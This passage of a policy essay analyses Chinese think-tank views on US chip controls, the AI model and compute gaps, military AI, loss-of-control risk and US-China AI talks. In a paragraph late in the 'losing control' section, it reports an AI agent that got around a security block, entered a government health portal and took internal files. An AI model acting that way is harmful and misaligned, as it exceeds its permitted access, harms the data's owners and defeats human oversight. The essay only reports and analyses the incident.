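These are ordinary problems of American government that an American critic might also have listed. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) supports Li's point about energy, describing China's huge expansion of power generation as a possible way to narrow the AI gap. But China lacks the chips to match its electricity supply, and the United States still leads in computing power despite its energy problems. Chan cited an estimate that big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026.

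### Harmful controls that also failed

In the Genesis essay, Li Yan wrote that China's "algorithmic breakthroughs came despite chip restrictions" and showed that progress is "not solely about stacking computing power". This is in tension with Li Zheng's defence of China's right to develop AI. CICIR analysts describe American controls both as a serious injury to China and as an obstacle Chinese engineers have overcome.

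Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different things. A policy can have a hostile aim and still fail. Controls can leave a country short of chips while its programmers get more out of those they have, so the damage appears in the number of data centres before the quality of models. Chinese companies may also have kept up only by paying more, waiting longer or serving fewer customers. And a control that hurts China for five years may help its chip industry over twenty, because Chinese buyers have to use domestic products.

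The descriptions conflict when they refer to the same result at the same time. If Chinese models have lost nothing, the controls have done little harm to Chinese AI so far, but if the controls have held those models back, Chinese algorithms have not made up the difference. The analysts seldom specify which result they mean, perhaps because both claims support asking Washington to lift the controls. Han's "computing power is power" is also hard to reconcile with Li Yan's view that computing power is only one factor.

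Chinese developers' success "despite" the restrictions does not show how much chips matter, because nobody can directly observe how far those developers would have got with more chips. Others have measured how far China trails in models and in computing power, and the two gaps are very different in size.

### The gap in models and the gap in computing power

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters, while the best American companies keep theirs closed. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached the same combined score on a set of benchmark tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

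The gap at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last figure grew to 93 only because a month passed without a stronger open model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of tasks that models can complete, and estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months.

These figures support Li Yan's view. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was also 177 days behind, although Amazon has no trouble buying Nvidia chips, so access to chips is not sufficient. But American companies can build better models than Ergo, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The gap between the countries could therefore be wider than three months.

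The gap in computing power is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to examine a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, with up to 286 megawatts of power for its AI computers, but it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

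Production figures support the same conclusion as the comparison of two sites, which could mislead on its own because China might spread its chips over many smaller sites. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also for Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to put more power into each chip and link many more chips together, but Somala and Bye think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The controls therefore appear to be working on chips.

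Better algorithms may partly explain why the two countries' models are only months apart when their hardware differs many times over. Li Yan made this point, and it fits Chan's testimony that Chinese industry concentrates on making models efficient. But American laboratories can adopt better algorithms too, and they have far more computing power for testing new ones.

Another likely reason is that China could get around the restrictions. Avdeev (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report on a Russian technology site that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computers in 2026 at the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Michael Parekh's newsletter *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) adds two more sources of help, smuggled Nvidia chips and distillation (training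 a model on the outputs of a stronger one). According to Fudan University, the American AI company Anthropic had warned in May 2026 that the same methods could bring Chinese laboratories within a few months of American ones.

Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its account is not neutral. Still, if Chinese companies were renting American chips on this scale and learning from American models, their success is weaker evidence that they could succeed without either.

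### American moves against Chinese models

By 2026 the argument had spread from chips to AI models. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of taking its data illegally, and members of Congress proposed new limits on research with Chinese institutions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University mentioned reports that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese large models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

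Li Yan commented on the wider campaign in People's Daily Online's *AI for good* (2026), which mostly paraphrases her. In her account, the US government sees AI leadership as central to its global position. She argues that attempts to block scientific and commercial exchange go against the way science advances and win little support, even in the United States. Some Americans, in her view, therefore present Chinese AI as a national security threat, which gives Washington a justification for containment and helps it win over allies.

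The article offers some evidence of an organised campaign, reporting that a group called Build American AI hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to promote American AI and disparage China's. That does not make every security concern a pretext, and People's Daily Online includes no reply from the Americans it criticises. Li's part ends with official phrases about "strategic stability" and a shared future in cyberspace, so it is a poorer guide to her own analysis than the Genesis essay.

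Events soon contradicted her suggestion that Americans were moving from blocking exchange to telling stories about a threat. In November 2026, according to Parekh, Washington and the American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. The CICIR team's forecast that controls would never loosen had already failed, but this was a real tightening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could now fall as much as nine months behind. If they stay within three or four months after losing most of their access to these chips and to distillation, Li Yan's claim about algorithms will have passed a much harder test than it had faced when she made it.

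## Military AI and AI security risks

The US Commerce Department defends its chip controls by citing what the Chinese military could do with AI. CICIR has arms control specialists who could respond with a detailed account of how the US military already uses AI, and its Chinese journals and restricted bulletins may contain one. In public, Guo Xiaobing and Li Yan, who each direct a research unit at CICIR, have discussed US military AI indirectly, through commentary on a Chinese white paper and on technology competition in general.

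### Guo Xiaobing on arms control

On 27 November 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. Guo (2025), who runs CICIR's Arms Control Studies Center, praised it the same day in *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China*, published in the *Global Times*, a party newspaper. Guo mentions AI only briefly, alongside outer space and cyberspace, as a new field that needs rules, and proposes that the United Nations lead in writing them, with every country taking part and developing countries getting a larger say.

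The article does not name the United States or mention autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command. Although its subject is arms control, its implied criticism of American conduct concerns trade. One of the principles Guo takes from the white paper is "balance", which includes opposing the abuse of "the concept of national security and export control measures" and defending developing countries' right to peaceful technology. Most readers would have understood this as an accusation that Washington uses export controls to hold other countries back.

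The white paper warns that better missile defence and the rapid growth of military AI are upsetting the balance between attack and defence and bringing new shocks to strategic stability, according to Jiang (2026), a policy brief on Chinese arms control. Jiang adds that Beijing blames the unilateralism of particular countries, not the technologies themselves. Guo left this warning out, although it would have supported a much sharper case against the United States.

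Guo is less reserved about missile defence. In a June 2025 essay on China-US Focus, Guo warned that a missile defence system could lead the world into conflict. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* lists Guo among the Chinese critics of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. Chinese scholars fear that if an American first strike destroyed most of China's nuclear weapons, a few interceptors could stop the rest. The same reasoning would apply to AI that helped the United States find hidden missiles, but Guo does not make this connection in the white paper article.

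The United Nations remedy is unlikely to bind the United States. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that at a Security Council meeting in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Washington would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The proposal would also constrain Beijing very little. Guo suggests no limits on China's own military AI and no inspections, and a body that needs broad agreement among all countries would probably take years to produce either.

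### What both militaries are building

CICIR's analysts have much to criticise in American military AI policy. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum that calls for "AI-first" armed forces and faster use of AI in training, intelligence analysis and combat. Hegseth said in remarks carried by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV in October that the United States intended to win the race in military AI. He was referring to weapons, whereas other American officials who speak of an AI arms race often mean economic or scientific leadership.

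CCTV also retold a CNN report of 19 September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a merchant ship on the high seas. The analyst's resulting report treated the ship as a nuclear threat. US forces were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the report and found that AI had helped produce it. This incident is stronger evidence for caution about American military AI than anything in Guo's article, although it also shows that a human check worked just in time.

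Qi Haotian of Peking University wrote on China-US Focus in June 2026 that AI is at the core of both China's and the US's plans for military modernisation. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the Chinese military, which he wants to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. Beijing also gives subsidies and tax breaks to technology companies that adapt civilian products for defence.

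Guo's article leaves all of this out and calls China "a builder of world peace". Li Yan, in an interview that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, reportedly described China's response to American pressure as technological self-reliance, economic openness, international cooperation and supervision of risks. The summary does not mention the Chinese military. Qi's essay shows that a Chinese scholar can tell foreigners that both militaries are competing, but researchers at an institute tied to the intelligence service may have less freedom to say so. Whatever the reason, the omission weakens the charge of arms racing, because someone who hears only about American programmes cannot judge whether the Pentagon is setting the pace or responding to China.

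In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not settle how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach a leader before that decision. In *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found both countries opaque about AI's role in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect attacks and carry orders. Any criticism of American secrecy on this subject by a CICIR analyst would therefore also apply to China.

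### Li Yan on losing control

Li Yan's interview was about US-China technology competition. Concordia AI's list of key points attributes her warnings only to "an expert from a leading national security think tank", but the full entry names her.

Li said that AI and related technologies would bring "unprecedented uncertainty to the world". She warned that people could lose control of advanced systems that keep learning by themselves, and noted that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had compared this risk to pandemics. She also warned that governments could misjudge each other because they are unsure what new technology can do, and that without good crisis management, a misjudgment could grow into a confrontation neither side could stop. The incident almost a year later, in which American forces nearly boarded a ship, shows how such a mistake might begin.

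She then argued that since 2015 US military planning has included "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to influence what people believe and how they decide, and that AI models with an ideological slant now give these operations a wider and subtler reach. This is the closest she comes to an accusation about military AI, and it concerns persuasion rather than autonomous weapons or targeting. Concordia AI's summary does not give the evidence for her claims.

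Li also argued that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war" and is repeating its earlier containment of the Soviet Union and Japan. The comparison with Japan helps CICIR's case more, because Japan was an American ally and any US effort to obstruct it could hardly have had a military motive. But the United States pressed Japan mainly over trade and market access, and did not try to cut it off from advanced computing.

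The warning about losing control is different because it does little to help China's case against Washington. A system that escapes its developers would be dangerous whether it came from California or Hangzhou, and China has several companies at or near the frontier. This part of the interview looks more like analysis than the rest, because a propagandist would have little reason to write it.

The warning became more concrete in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data ran into a security block, devised a way around it, entered a government health portal and took internal files. CCTV called it the first case of an AI breaking into a government system on its own initiative. The behaviour came from how the agent pursued its task, so a Chinese agent could fail in the same way.

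### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety, which usually means protection from accidents, and security, which means protection from enemies. It appears in 食品安全 (food safety), 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 国家安全 (national security). 人工智能安全 (AI safety or AI security) can therefore mean making AI systems behave as their developers intend, protecting them from hackers, or protecting the country from what AI makes possible. An English translator has to choose between the two words, and the choice can make the same article seem to be about technical research or about military matters.

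Official lists show how broadly the word "security" is used. In February 2025, China's top leaders classed AI risks under public security, along with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A September 2025 technical standard on responding to AI emergencies covers harmful or illegal content, data leaks and attacks on models, but not loss of control.

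A December 2024 essay by the head of the office at CICIR's research centre on Xi's security concept gives a longer list of risks. According to Concordia AI's summary, they include inputs designed to fool a model, decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes, cyberattacks, social disruption, and developing more slowly than other countries. Most Western AI safety researchers would accept every item except the last, which concerns a country's position rather than a machine's behaviour.

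If falling behind is a security risk, then American chip controls threaten China in the same broad sense as a deepfake or a cyberattack, and containment becomes a matter of 安全 ("safety" or "security"). The Chinese word makes this argument easier to express, but English speakers can make the same argument, as Congress did in the 2018 export control law. Officials in each country now consider the other's progress a danger.

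Listing these risks together hides a conflict between them, because a country that wants to build faster for fear of falling behind may also need to slow down to keep control of its systems. The CICIR essay rejects "development first, governance later" and calls for both more development and earlier regulation. Its practical proposals include research on how models reach their answers, measures to prevent AI from being used to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and an international AI institution under the United Nations. Concordia AI's summary does not specify whether development or regulation should take priority when they conflict. It notes that the essay, unlike Li Yan's later interview, does not explicitly discuss loss of control.

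### The minister's version

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about national security in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, on 15 April 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* reports that AI was the only technology Chen singled out in a paragraph on technological change. He described AI's growth as explosive, said that advanced nations were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up, and warned that AI could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and the way governments run their societies.

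Chen and the CICIR writers agree that AI is dangerous in itself and that foreign obstruction is part of the danger, but Chen is much vaguer. Concordia AI reads a concern about loss of control into the minister's call for technology that is "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". This is thin evidence, because the phrase is a stock slogan and 可控, "controllable", also appears in the usual expression for technology that China can make and run without foreign suppliers. Li Yan added to the minister's published position by naming the loss of human control directly and explaining why she feared misjudgment between governments.

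### Talks with Washington

Li Yan's argument supports AI talks between China and the United States, however hostile she thinks Washington is, because the crisis mechanisms she considers necessary would need both governments to take part. Someone who believes that the United States is trying to hold China back could reasonably conclude instead that such talks are pointless, or that Washington must lift its chip controls first. According to Concordia AI's summary, Li ends by describing governance as a challenge the whole world shares, and she sets no condition about chips.

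Li Zheng, whose January 2024 essay argued that export controls could not remove strategic risks, has taken a similar position. In July 2024 Li urged both countries to look for new models of cooperation. In January 2025 Li expected the incoming Trump administration to tighten export controls but thought its pragmatism might ease the pressure in some sectors. That forecast has proved more accurate than the CICIR team's prediction four months later that controls would "only tighten, never loosen", and it gives China a reason to negotiate. By March 2026 Li was more critical, writing that a stable balance of power depends on managing uncertainty and that Trump manufactures it.

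Neither author treats containment as a reason to refuse talks. CICIR's May 2026 report on coexistence is consistent with this, since its Chinese version describes seeking cooperation "through struggle". But that phrase also suggests that the report may treat talks as part of the struggle.

The US and China held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it then lapsed. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a new one. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks in New York that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round in November.

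According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. This format suits China's complaints about chips, because the same officials can discuss AI and trade restrictions together. It does less to address Li Yan's fear of misjudgment, since trade negotiators do not command ships or missiles. A separate agreement covers crisis communications between the two militaries, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement gave few details.

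The incident channel is also vague. Kevin Rudd, the global chair of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already operating. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system.

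The negotiators will also have to agree on what counts as an incident, which could be difficult because 安全 is such a broad term. Bessent's description fits a model that breaks into a hospital's computers. China's emergency standard also covers illegal content, and lists large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of its most serious category. Under that definition, Beijing could use the channel to report an American chatbot's political output, which Washington would probably consider free speech even though Li Yan would call it cognitive warfare.
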